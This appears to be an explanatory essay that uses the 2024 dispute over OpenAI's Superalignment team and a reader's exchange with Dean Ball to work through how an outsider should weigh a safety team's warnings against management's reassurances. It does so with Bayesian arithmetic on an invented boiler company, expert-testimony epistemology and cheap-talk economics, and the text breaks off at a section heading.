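# How much weight to give a safety team's warnings when management says all is well

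## The 2024 argument over OpenAI's safety team, and the terms it needs

Organisations that build hazardous things, such as spacecraft, drugs or powerful AI systems, usually employ people to look for ways those things could do harm. Sometimes these people say something is wrong while their managers say it isn't. A regulator or an outside board member usually can't inspect the hardware or the code, so they have to decide what to believe largely from what each side says and does. Philosophers study this as a problem about testimony (believing something on another person's word). Economists study what people with their own interests can credibly tell each other, and organisational researchers look at what happened to past warnings.

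Here, a *concern* is a statement by someone inside an organisation that a product, decision or practice may cause serious harm, and a *reassurance* is a statement by those in charge that the matter is safe or under control. Neither term implies that the speaker is right. How to weigh one against the other is an old question, but two people stated it unusually plainly in 2024 when they argued about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

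### The end of the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a research team called Superalignment. "Alignment" is the field's word for getting AI systems to do what people intend, and the team was to work out how to do that for systems much smarter than humans. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI's announcement, said the company was creating the team because it thought such systems could arrive within the decade and it had no method for controlling them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead the team. OpenAI gave them four years and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far.

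The team lasted ten months. Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike publicly explained his resignation on Friday 17 May. That day, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reported, OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts instead of keeping it as a separate unit.

The two leaders' parting statements were very different in tone. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Sutskever was confident OpenAI would build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point", and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny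 products". In posts quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), he added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that he was worried the company was not on course to be ready for its next generations of models. Sutskever's reassurance makes it hard to count his departure, like Leike's, as a vote against OpenAI.

Management's reply was milder than the later argument suggests. Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do" and that the company was committed to doing it (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). The next day Greg Brockman, the president, published a longer note in both their names. They wrote that OpenAI did not yet know when it would reach its safety bar for releases, and that it was fine if that delayed them. They also favored a different approach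 to AI safety, with more weight on testing the models then under development and less on theories about future ones. So part of the quarrel was between people who agreed there was a danger but disagreed about what to work on.

Leike's complaint about computing power was the easiest to check. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, all of whom said that it never received anything close to the promised share. They also said that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity between the quarterly budgets. Five of them said the problem got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Altman, with Sutskever's vote, and then took him back; one said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. These accounts support Leike's claim of a shortage fairly well. It is less clear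 whether OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One source thought it could have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth, in which case a small share in the first year would have been consistent with the promise.

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous for fear of losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit papers allowed it to take back shares that former employees had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had never used it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May OpenAI told former staff it would not cancel anyone's vested shares, and released most former staff from their promise not to criticise it.

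### Dean Ball and his reader

Within days, Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, responded in *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He suspected that OpenAI was making "a healthy move", mainly because he thought safety work does better when a company spreads it through every team. The Information reported that several AI safety experts also thought keeping the team separate might have been a mistake, but added that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would put safety first.

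A reader commenting at Hyperdimensional objected that OpenAI was closing the team because its leaders had walked out in protest, not in order to integrate safety into everything. Ball answered that the company had said it was integrating the researchers, and that other AI companies had recently done much the same. He saw little concrete evidence that OpenAI was trivialising safety, beyond the word of people who had resigned or lost their jobs and "who had just lost an internal power struggle". He thought it wrong to treat Leike and his colleagues as credible narrators.

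Ball then said that, as a general rule, he updates his views on the basis of "concrete actions, not on claims people make". He applied this rule to evidence both for and against OpenAI. Leike's allegations had moved him less than the exit papers, the Model Spec (OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave), and the company's release of very capable models without any notable safety incident.

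The reader challenged a weak point in Ball's argument by asking how he knew that OpenAI was integrating the team, other than from the company's own statements. If Ball would not take the word of former employees, the reader asked, why would he trust "the remaining staff, with all their stock options to think of"? The reader thought it odd to assume that the people speaking out were the ones lying, since they were damaging their own holdings, and asked what would count if complaints from anyone who had left did not. Finally, the reader said that Ball's own post had described managers ignoring safety staff before the two space shuttle disasters, yet he now wanted people to ignore a safety team "because management has said that everything is fine".

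Ball denied telling anybody to ignore the team. He had, after all, written an article about the situation, and had said only that claims from disgruntled employees did not change his view of it much. He also said he would change his mind if there were a single case of an AI model behaving in the ways that people worried about extinction predict.

The reader's charge is unfair as worded. Ball never argued that OpenAI was safe because Altman said so, and he told the reader that he was not there to defend the company. But the reader is right about integration, where Ball did rely on management's claim. If Ball updates only on actions, he should have given the sentence "we are integrating the team" about as much credit as he gave Leike's thread.

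The rule of giving actions more weight than words is harder to apply than it sounds, though it appeals because people in a quarrel say all sorts of things. Leike's resignation was an action, while the Model Spec is at least partly a claim, since in it a company describes its intentions. Outsiders also learn of most actions inside a company only because somebody tells them. Refusing a team its computing power is a concrete action, for example, but the public knows of it through six anonymous people. The exit papers stand out because both sides agreed on what they contained. That is a good reason to give them a lot of weight, but it has more to do with corroboration than with the difference between actions and words.

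A company's actions can also be ambiguous. OpenAI disbanded a later safety team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026, and that July it put its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). The chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that this gave safety work an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models, while critics said that it left the safety staff less able to delay a launch. A company that sincerely believed in integrating safety into research would have made these changes, but so would one that found separate safety teams a nuisance, and an outsider could not tell which it was from the organisation chart alone.

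Other observers drew the opposite lesson from the departures of 2024. Lawfare set Leike's exit beside those of Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, and recalled that the directors who tried to remove Altman had also said they could not trust him to be candid about safety. One aggrieved person is easy to explain away, and it takes more explaining when a researcher, a governance specialist and a board all complain of something similar. (How much more depends on whether they formed their views separately or over the same lunches.)

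Ball has since joined OpenAI. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would lead a new team there to work on the company's AI policy and internal governance, and his think tank's notice, FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), gave 6 July as his first day. He took the job two years after his 2024 post, so it gives little reason to read the post differently. His argument with the reader is also still relevant. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026. The company said they had breached its trust, while the researchers said they were fired for putting safety first.

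### Three questions in one

The word "ignore" caused much of the heat in the exchange because it conflates three questions: whether a concern is evidence at all, how strong that evidence is, and what anyone should do about it. Ball's "not much" answers only the second. The reader took it to mean both "no evidence" and "do nothing", but neither follows. A board that gives a concern a one-in-ten chance of being right may still have good reason to pay for an inquiry if the inquiry is cheap and the potential harm is enormous. A board may also fully believe a concern but have no useful remedy.

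It also matters which of Leike's claims is being judged. He said that his team had gone short of computing power, that the company was putting products ahead of safety, and that it was not on course to handle what it would build next. The first is a factual claim about budgets, the second is a judgement about priorities, and the third is a forecast. A sensible outsider could fully accept the first and remain quite unsure about the third. Whether OpenAI was right to break up the team is a separate question, and Ball's case for doing so might hold even if everything in Leike's thread were true.

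### Prior, update and likelihood ratio

Three terms from probability theory keep these questions separate. A person's *prior* is the probability they give a claim before hearing a particular piece of evidence. To *update* is to change that probability in response to the evidence. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of hearing this report if the danger is real, divided by the probability of hearing the same report if the danger is not real.

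Bayes' rule, which carries the name of the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, connects the three. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a household has a kitchen fire on one evening in a thousand, and that its smoke alarm sounds on 95% of evenings with a fire and, because of burnt toast, on 1% of evenings without one. The likelihood ratio is 95% divided by 1%, or 95. The odds of a fire were 1 to 999 before the alarm sounded, so they are now 95 to 999, a probability of a little under 9%.

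Counting evenings gives the same answer and shows why the multiplication works. Out of 100,000 evenings, 100 have a fire, and the alarm sounds on 95 of those. It also sounds on 999 of the 99,900 evenings without a fire. In total, the alarm sounds on 1,094 evenings, of which 95 have a fire.

The alarm is strong evidence of a fire, since it multiplied the odds by 95. A fire is still unlikely, because fires are so rare. Even so, it would be foolish to stay on the sofa, because checking the kitchen takes half a minute and the house is worth a great deal. The decision to check depends on the consequences of acting and of not acting, which Bayes' rule doesn't include.

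The same calculation works for reassurances. Suppose a flatmate calls out that it's only toast. If he is in the kitchen, he might say this on 80% of the evenings when the alarm is false and on 2% of those when there is a fire. The likelihood ratio is 2 divided by 80, or one fortieth, and the odds of a fire drop to about 1 in 420. If he is in bed upstairs and always shouts that it's only toast, he is equally likely to say it whether or not there is a fire, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same as they were after the alarm.

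In these terms, Ball was saying that Leike's thread had a likelihood ratio not far above 1, because someone who had just lost a power struggle would complain about the winners whether or not they were neglecting safety. The reader was saying the same about the company's statements, because people with shares to protect would call the reorganisation an integration whether or not it was one. Both could be right, in which case neither the thread nor the reply should change an outsider's view much, and that view will depend mostly on their prior.

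Ball told one commenter that they simply had "very different epistemic priors". Such a difference can hide agreement about how strong the evidence is. Suppose two people hear the same concern and both give it a likelihood ratio of 3. One moves from 1% to about 3%, and the other from 50% to 75%. The first will honestly report that the concern didn't change his mind much, though he gave it as much weight as the second did.

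## How far a warning and a reassurance should each move a belief

Ball and his reader each had a view of how much weight to give a safety team's warnings against its managers' reassurances, but neither had a way to calculate it. Nobody can calculate it exactly for OpenAI, but working through an invented company takes only arithmetic and shows what an outsider would need to know about each side.

### A boiler company

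Suppose a company makes household boilers, and 5% of its new models still have a serious flaw when they reach the safety team. The team issues warnings for 60% of the flawed models and 15% of the sound ones. An outside director, who can't test boilers herself, learns of a warning about the latest model. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4, so her odds that the model is flawed rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%.

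Out of 8,000 new models, the team would warn about 240 of the 400 flawed ones and 1,140 of the 7,600 sound ones. As with the smoke alarm, most of its 1,380 warnings would be false because the danger is rare.

Now the managers say that the boiler is safe. Suppose they say this about 95% of sound models and 80% of flawed ones. Of the 1,380 models that drew a warning, they would vouch for 1,083 sound ones and 192 flawed ones, which leaves the director at about 15%. Their reassurance has hardly moved her. (If these managers ever declined to reassure her, that would take her to about 46%, because they so rarely decline.)

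Other managers might vouch for 95% of sound models but only 10% of flawed ones, perhaps because they say nothing until they have seen the boiler tested. Their reassurance lowers the director's estimate that the model is flawed to about 2%, which is less than it was before the team's warning. The warning still affects her estimate, which would be about 0.5% without it.

A safety team that warned about 90% of flawed models and 85% of sound ones would miss fewer flaws than the original team. But its warning would raise the director's estimate of the chance that a model is flawed only from 5% to 5.3%.

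The weight each side deserves depends on how differently it would speak if the facts were different, not on its rank. Knowing that a team catches nine flaws in ten helps the director very little in deciding how much weight to give a warning until she also knows how often the team warns about sound boilers, and that second figure tends to matter more. If the original team caught 90% of flaws instead of 60%, its warning would raise her estimate of the chance of a flaw to 24%. If it still caught 60% but cut its false alarm rate from 15% to 5%, its warning would raise her estimate to 39%.

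Researchers have measured these percentages in a few fields, which a later section covers. Elsewhere an outsider has to guess them, partly from what each speaker stands to gain. The calculation also assumes that what the managers say depends only on the state of the boiler, but in practice managers often reassure people because somebody has raised an alarm. The figures to guess are therefore how often managers give reassurance after a correct warning and how often they do so after a mistaken one.

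### Ten signatures

Suppose nine more engineers sign the warning. If all ten reviewed the boiler separately, and each has the same track record as the original team, the director could multiply her odds of a flaw by 4 ten times, which would make her practically certain there is one. But if the nine signed because they trust the first engineer, her estimate should stay at 17%.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the reason in a paper about how a novice should choose between experts who disagree. As Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, showed, the ratio for two agreeing reports is the ratio for the first one multiplied by this fraction:

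P(second agrees | first has warned, flaw) / P(second agrees | first has warned, no flaw)

A blind follower always backs a colleague's warning, whether it is correct or mistaken. The ratio of the follower's chance of backing a correct warning to their chance of backing a mistaken one is therefore 1, and the second signature adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who backs the colleague's warnings 80% of the time, or 40%, if they are just as likely to back a mistaken warning as a correct one. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

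The second engineer's agreement is evidence only if she is more likely to agree when the first engineer is right than when the first is wrong. That can be true even if she has heard the first engineer's reasons, provided she tries hard to find something wrong with them. If she backs 80% of correct warnings and 40% of mistaken ones, her signature raises the director's estimate that the warning is correct from 17% to 30%. A completely separate review with the same record as the first engineer's would raise it to 46%.

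Reassurances work the same way as warnings. A chief executive, a press officer and a company lawyer who all repeat one briefing have given one reassurance between them. The larger group doesn't automatically deserve more weight, since a few reliable people who think for themselves can provide stronger evidence than many who copy each other.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether sources are repeating one another, but small disagreements between their accounts help. Kahn's six sources on the Superalignment team's computing power differed over when the trouble began, which is a modest sign that they weren't all repeating the same story.

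### When a warning changes one's opinion of the team

So far the director has known how reliable the team is. Usually she would be unsure of that as well, and the warning itself tells her something about it. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, modelled this for scientific instruments. In their model a source is either perfectly reliable, and reports a problem when there is one and only then, or it is a randomiser, which reports a problem with some fixed probability whatever the facts. The listener doesn't know which kind she has. If r is her probability that the source is reliable, and a is the chance that a randomiser reports a problem, a report of a problem has a likelihood ratio of

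(r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a)

The boiler team's figures fit this exactly if the director gives the team a 45% chance of being reliable and thinks an unreliable team would warn about 3 models in 11 at random. Across 8,000 models, 5% of them flawed, reliable teams would then give 180 warnings, all correct, and guessing teams would give 1,200, of which 60 would be correct by chance. So one warning lowers the chance that the team is reliable from 45% to 13% and raises the chance of a flaw from 5% to 17%.

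The director should trust the team less after a warning but still move towards what it says. Flaws are rare, so a reliable team would rarely warn, and any warning is therefore some evidence that the team is guessing. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, found the same pattern in a lottery with 100 tickets. One witness, who has a 75% chance of telling the truth, reports that ticket 1 has won. Another, equally trustworthy, then reports that ticket 2 has won. The second report lowers trust in each witness to about 43%, yet it raises the probability that ticket 2 won from 1 in 396 to the same 43%. People seem to reason in roughly this way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their trust in independent sources and in sources with a shared background, and the results supported Bovens and Hartmann's model.

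A board that marks its safety staff down for being alarmist, and then discounts their next alarm because of the low mark, counts the rarity of flaws against them twice. Suppose the boiler team tests the boiler model again from scratch and warns again. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the two warnings together have a ratio of 12, which puts the chance of a flaw at 39% and brings trust in the team back up to 35%. If the director had instead written down "13% reliable" after the first warning and judged the second by that figure alone, she would have put the chance of a flaw at only 25%. Her low opinion of the team came entirely from the possibility that the boiler is sound. If the boiler is flawed, the first warning counts in the team's favour, and the chance that the team is reliable is 75%.

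With the boiler team's figures, one warning each from two separate teams is stronger evidence than two warnings from the same team, as one would expect (46% against 39%). But Bovens and Hartmann proved that this holds only when (1 − r)(1 − a) is less than one half. Suppose a team has just a 20% chance of being reliable (r = 0.2) and, if it is guessing, warns about only one model in ten (a = 0.1). Two warnings from that team have a ratio of 26, while one warning each from two such teams has a ratio of about 12. A guessing team would hardly ever warn twice in a row about the same boiler, so two warnings are good evidence that the team isn't guessing.

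This result assumes that unreliable sources answer at random, which people mostly don't. McGrew makes this objection to the version of the model in Bovens and Hartmann's book *Bayesian epistemology*. An imperfect witness is usually either trying to tell the truth, perhaps with a poor memory, or trying to avoid it, and neither produces random answers. An engineer who misreads a gauge in March because he misunderstands it will misread it in June too. A second person's opinion is therefore usually worth more than hearing from the first person again.

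In this model, a second warning can also leave the director less worried than the first did. Suppose she thinks a team is as likely to be reliable as not, and that an unreliable team will report trouble 90% of the time wherever it looks. The team reports a mildly worrying sign, found in 30% of flawed boilers and 10% of sound ones, and her estimate of the chance that the boiler is flawed rises from 5% to 5.9%. It then reports a second, different sign of the same strength, and her estimate falls to 5.5%. A reliable team would seldom find both signs even in a flawed boiler, so the second report mainly convinces her that this team objects to everything, which is a common complaint about safety teams. Her reaction is reasonable, but only because the signs are weak and the team was already likely to raise false alarms. A manager who has stopped listening may not have checked either condition.

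### Specific warnings and general unease

Now suppose the boiler has twenty parts, each equally likely to be the flawed one, and the team names the pressure valve. If correct warnings name the right part and mistaken ones are spread evenly across all twenty, the probability that the valve is flawed is again 17%. The chance of a flaw in the valve was only 0.25% before the warning, but the team was also unlikely to name the valve by mistake, and the two effects cancel out.

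McGrew distinguishes between claims that are improbable only because they are detailed and claims that are improbable because of their type. A witness who reports meeting a neighbour walking a collie called Daisy is no less credible for it, because only the detail is improbable, but a witness who reports that the neighbour was walking an elephant called Daisy is less credible. So a warning about a familiar kind of failure shouldn't lose credibility for being precise, though a warning about a kind of failure nobody has ever seen will make people trust its author somewhat less, at least at first.

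Precision really pays when a second reviewer, working separately, names the same part. Two separate warnings of an unspecified flaw took the director to 46%. If both name the valve, she goes to 94%, because two mistaken reviewers would hit on the same part only one time in twenty. (If the valve is the part that everyone in the trade frets about, much of this gain disappears.)

General unease can't be corroborated in this way, because two uneasy people may be worried about different things. It also has a lower likelihood ratio than a specific warning because it is more common when the boiler is sound, as plenty of engineers feel uneasy about anything new. Leike's claim about the shortage of computing power was specific enough for other people to confirm or deny, whereas a colleague who agreed with his forecast would mostly have been sharing his judgement.

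### Reassurances before and after anyone has looked

The two sets of managers in the boiler example could be the same people in different weeks. On the day the warning arrives, like the flatmate upstairs in bed, they would probably call the boiler safe whether it was or not. A fortnight later, after engineers have run the valve cold forty times, they would be much less likely to call it safe if the valve had stuck, so only the later statement answers the concern. If the managers had already vouched for the boiler before the team spoke up, the director's 5% may well include that assurance, and she shouldn't count it again just because they have repeated it.

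Reassurances often take the form "we have seen no evidence of a problem", and their worth depends on how hard anyone looked. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, tested whether people take this into account. They gave 97 sixth-form students short dialogues in which, for example, one speaker argued that a drug was safe because experiments had found no side effects. The speaker cited either one experiment or fifty, and had read about them in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated how convinced the other speaker should be. Both the number of experiments and the source clearly affected the ratings, and fifty experiments reported in a good source raised them by more than the two effects added together.

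This is what we'd expect from Bayes' rule, because the quality of the evidence and the reliability of the source multiply. A source of doubtful reliability can therefore move a belief only by a limited amount. On the Bovens and Hartmann reading of the boiler team, one warning can't raise the director's belief above 17%, however alarming the memo, because a team that was guessing could have written the same memo.

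An outsider who can't follow the engineering can still notice whether a reassurance engages with the warning. Goldman imagines a debate in which one expert offers a rebuttal to each of her opponent's arguments, and her opponent never rebuts hers. A novice who can't judge the rebuttals still has some evidence of which expert knows more. "The valve stuck because the test rig had frozen, and it passed once we thawed the rig" responds to the boiler team's specific warning, while "Safety is our highest priority" could be a reply to any boiler warning. Goldman is more doubtful that quick, fluent answers are evidence of expertise, because a well-coached witness or a press office can give those too.

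### When the data are open to inspection

Much of this matters less if the director can see the test results. A flaw makes the valve stick, the sticking shows up in the test log, and an engineer reads the log and warns. If the director has read and understood the log herself, the warning has nothing to add, because the log was the engineer's only reason for giving it. The term in probability theory is that the log *screens off* the warning from the flaw:

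P(flaw | log and warning) = P(flaw | log)

Suppose that half of flawed boilers produce a log as bad as this one, but only 1% of sound boilers do. Such a log is 50 times as likely to come from a flawed boiler, so it raises the director's belief that the boiler is flawed from 5% to about 72%. If she then multiplied the odds by another 4 because the team had also warned her, she would reach 91%, but she would be counting the log twice. Whether a chief engineer or a trainee handed her the log no longer matters. The managers' opinion also adds nothing if they formed it from the same log.

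The log makes its source's authority irrelevant only if it contains everything the warning rests on and the reader can judge it as well as its author can. Each condition is rarely fully met. The engineer may remember a bad test that nobody wrote up, or know from twenty years' experience what a valve looks like before it fails. Whoever handed over the log may also have chosen it from several. So the source's authority should usually still count a little, though a good argument can easily outweigh it.

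A second experiment by Hahn and colleagues offers a loose parallel. They asked 120 undergraduates how strongly they believed an energy drink would give them energy, before and after reading an argument for it from either a consumer watchdog or a junk email. When the argument consisted of praise from athletes, the watchdog's version changed more minds. When it consisted of test statistics, or of nonsense about bubbles, the source made no significant difference. These results are only suggestive, because each group had just twenty students and they had to take the statistics on trust.

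### Choosing between experts without the data

People outside a company usually can't use the log, either because the company keeps it confidential or because they wouldn't understand it. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't tell whether it is true. The novices he describes face arguments made largely of such statements, so they have to judge the experts instead. He lists five kinds of evidence they can use: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree, what third parties and credentials indicate about each expert's competence, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

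He thinks track records may be the best of the five, because non-experts can sometimes check a claim later that only experts can assess now. Only an astronomer can predict today that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in the next century, but on that day anyone there can look up and check. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about the subject.

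Warnings are harder to score than predictions of eclipses. If the company replaces a valve because of a warning, nobody finds out whether the old one would have failed. Public tests come mostly from warnings that managers overruled, and for very rare disasters even those may take decades. An excellent safety team can therefore have almost no track record, and so can managers who are right to overrule it, because nobody reports that a boiler didn't explode.

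*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman. It agrees that laypeople have little hope of settling the technical question themselves, but also doubts that assessing the experts will reliably give them a better justified judgement. That may be about right for a member of the public watching a company dispute from a distance.

Unlike these novices, a director or a regulator can send in someone who can read the log. She then has to judge the competence and honesty of one examiner, whom she can choose from outside the dispute, instead of weighing the two parties to it. If the company refuses to let the examiner in, she still has to rely on what the two sides say.

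The safety team and management may each have their own reasons for what they say. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what to believe when all the available experts may be biased, or when nobody knows which of them are, and suggests that people are often in this position. Anyone reading about OpenAI in May 2024 certainly was.

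## When a speaker's motives are a reason to discount what they say

Ball gave Leike's thread little weight because its author had just lost a power struggle. Many people discount warnings from former employees in this way, and the argument has three steps:

1. The speaker lost a fight inside the organisation.
2. People who lose such fights complain whether or not they are right.
3. So the complaint tells an outsider little about who was right.

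The logic is sound. If losers complain equally often whether they are right or wrong, the likelihood ratio of a complaint is 1. Any weakness must be in the first two steps.

### Losing the fight

Nearly everyone whose concern reaches the newspapers has lost an argument inside the company, since people who win there have little reason to go public. If a safety team member lost an argument about the concern itself, that means only that her managers weren't persuaded. It counts against her only if they are more likely to reject mistaken warnings than correct ones.

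In the boiler example, a warning raised the director's estimate of a flaw from 5% to 17%. If the managers overrule 80% of mistaken warnings and only 20% of correct ones, she should return to 5% when she learns that they overruled this one. If they overrule 80% of both kinds, she should stay at 17%. In either case, the managers' decision to overrule the warning and their reassurance express the same judgement, so she shouldn't lower her estimate twice.

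Dates help here. A grudge can't explain a memo that the engineer wrote before the quarrel began.

### How often losers complain

Suppose the boiler engineers have all lost a quarrel with management. They still give honest warnings about 60% of flawed models and 15% of sound ones, but when they have no honest concern, a fifth of them now warn anyway out of spite. The director therefore hears warnings about 68% of flawed models and 32% of sound ones, so a warning raises her estimate of the chance that a model is flawed from 5% to only 10%. If nine tenths of the engineers were that spiteful, a warning would raise it to only 5.2%, and Ball would be right to dismiss it.

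So the argument depends on how common spiteful complaints are, and people who make it rarely offer a figure. Sutskever, one of the Superalignment team's two leaders, had voted to fire Altman and lost, yet he left expressing confidence in the company. Two leaders are too few to establish a rate, and OpenAI's exit papers gave departing employees a reason to be polite, but his case shows that people who lose a dispute don't always complain publicly.

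A grudge also explains some complaints better than others. A bitter engineer can safely say that the company has lost its way, because nobody can prove otherwise. If she falsely says that the valve stuck in eleven of forty tests, the company can publish the log to refute her. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes these as two ends of a continuum. At one end the listener can verify what she hears, so speakers can withhold information but can't lie, and at the other end speakers can say anything without a direct penalty. The discount for a grudge should shrink as a claim gets easier to check, so Ball's discount suits Leike's remark about shiny products better than his complaint about computing power.

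### The same argument against managers

Ball's reader saw that the same argument applies to managers, who have shares to protect and release dates to meet. It may be stronger against them, because a company accused of negligence nearly always denies it, while many employees who lose internal disputes leave quietly. The stakes can be large. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026.

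A speaker's motive is a reason to discount a statement only if it makes them likely to say it even when it is false. If any motive were enough for dismissal, an outsider would have nobody left to listen to. Suppose the boiler company pays a tester $500 for every flaw that an outside laboratory confirms. She has a strong financial motive to report flaws, but it is no reason to discount her reports, because a false one earns her nothing. If the company paid her $500 for every report, confirmed or not, there would be good reason to discount them heavily.

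A manager's shares in the company can make his assurances more or less credible, depending on when he can sell them. If he has to keep them for ten years, he stands to lose a lot of money if a boiler explodes, so he has good reason to find out whether it is safe before he vouches for it. He has less reason to check if he can sell in the spring, because he then mainly needs the boiler to last the winter.

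### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when making it does not in itself hurt the speaker, whether or not it is true. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such statements can still be informative, because the listener acts on what she hears and the speaker may care a great deal about what she does. They imagine Sally, who is applying to a company with one demanding job and one undemanding one. If high ability would make her bored in the undemanding job and low ability would leave her overwhelmed in the demanding one, she will describe her ability truthfully and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the company learns nothing from her description.

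Most disputes are somewhere in between, because the speaker and listener want similar but not identical things. Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed this case in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A speaker knows some quantity, such as how dangerous a boiler is, and a listener chooses what to do about it. They proved that in equilibrium (when neither side could do better by changing its approach) the speaker in effect divides the scale into bands and reveals only which band the truth is in.

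Suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the engineer always wants the director to act as though it were 10 points higher than it is. If the director believed exact figures, the engineer would add 10 to them. If the director then learned to subtract 10, the engineer would add 20, and so on, so she can't trust exact figures. But she can trust the engineer to choose truthfully between two words, "minor" for danger below 30 and "serious" for danger above 30. She then acts as though the danger were 15 when she hears "minor" and 65 when she hears "serious", the middle of each range. If the danger is 20, the engineer wants her to act on 30. "Minor" would lead her to act on a figure 15 points too low and "serious" on one 35 points too high, so the engineer truthfully says "minor". The line is at 30 because, at that level of danger, either word would miss the engineer's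 preferred figure of 40 by 25 points.

Three bands are possible when the bias is 5 points, but only one is possible when it is 25 or more, and the director then learns nothing from what the engineer says.

If the managers have the opposite bias, they want the director to act as though the danger were 10 points lower than it is. Their dividing line between "under control" and "serious" is then 70. If the engineer says "serious" and the managers say "under control", both can be speaking honestly by their own standards, and the danger is between 30 and 70. This assumes that each side speaks as if the director were listening to nobody else. The unexpected statements are the most informative, because the managers say "serious" only when the danger is above 70, and the engineer says "minor" only when it is below 30.

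A listener who knows roughly how biased a speaker is can correct for the bias. Farrell and Rabin point out that if the listener instead treats everything as babble, the speaker might as well babble, which then justifies the listener. A board could easily get into this position with its safety staff. Farrell and Rabin also note that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts.

### Yes-men

A junior engineer may want only a good appraisal, with no wish to steer the board. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how this can distort what she reports. When a firm can't measure the quality of her work directly, it relies on her supervisor's opinion. He has little to compare her findings with except his own impression, so findings that match it look like good work. If she has some idea of what he thinks, she has a reason to shade her report towards it. Incentive pay meant to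 make her work hard therefore also makes her less honest, and Prendergast found that a firm may sometimes do better without it.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. That may be right in theory, but an outsider can't assume that a particular company has written such a contract.

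If Prendergast's account is right, a manager can sincerely say that all his people think the boiler is safe when he is mostly hearing his own opinion repeated back to him. He may also have helped to deceive himself. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models people whose present happiness depends partly on what they expect, and who therefore choose how to interpret and remember news about the future. Whole organisations can end up in denial this way. The managers' sincerity is therefore weaker evidence that all is well than an outsider might hope.

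A statement that contradicts the speaker's boss is usually better evidence than one that agrees with him, because employees have an incentive to agree. This also applies within safety teams. A junior researcher whose appraisal depends on a head of safety known for pessimism has a reason to find danger, so her agreement with him deserves the same suspicion.

### Why an organisation might want one-sided staff

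Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in their 1999 paper "Advocates" that employing neutral investigators isn't better than employing advocates. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains and extends their central idea. An organisation needs the cases for and against a decision. It can't easily verify what its investigators have found, so it rewards them according to what it decides.

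If the boiler company employed one investigator and gave her a bonus whenever her findings changed its plans, she would have a reason to stop looking after her first discovery. If she found a flaw, the company would postpone the launch. If she then found a good reason to go ahead, the two findings would cancel out, the company would revert to its original plan and she would lose her bonus. The company could instead employ one person to look for reasons to delay and another to look for reasons to press on, and reward each when the decision went their way. Both would then have an incentive to search. Courts do something similar with prosecutors and defence lawyers.

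Beniers and colleagues noticed a problem with having both sides search at once. Once one side has found something, the other can at best restore the original plan. She will give up unless the company also rewards her for restoring it, but then she can sometimes collect the reward for doing nothing. Taking turns avoids this because the company can set the second person's reward after hearing from the first, though it takes longer or leaves less time for each search. Governments often draw up budgets this way, with ministries making the case for spending before the finance ministry looks for cuts.

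On this view, one-sidedness can be part of a safety team's job, just as it is part of a defence lawyer's. But advocates in the model can't forge or conceal evidence, so it supports one-sided searching much more than one-sided assertion. The person who decides is also separate from both advocates, whereas in most companies the managers argue for one side and then decide. An outside director or a regulator is closer to the model's judge.

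Repetition is another check on bias. *A Theory of Advocates* describes a planner who repeatedly consults the same biased adviser. She learns how accurate the advice is, which gives the adviser less reason to slant it. Someone who resigns in public gives advice only once, so this check is weaker for them than for a team that will give more warnings.

### What Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up

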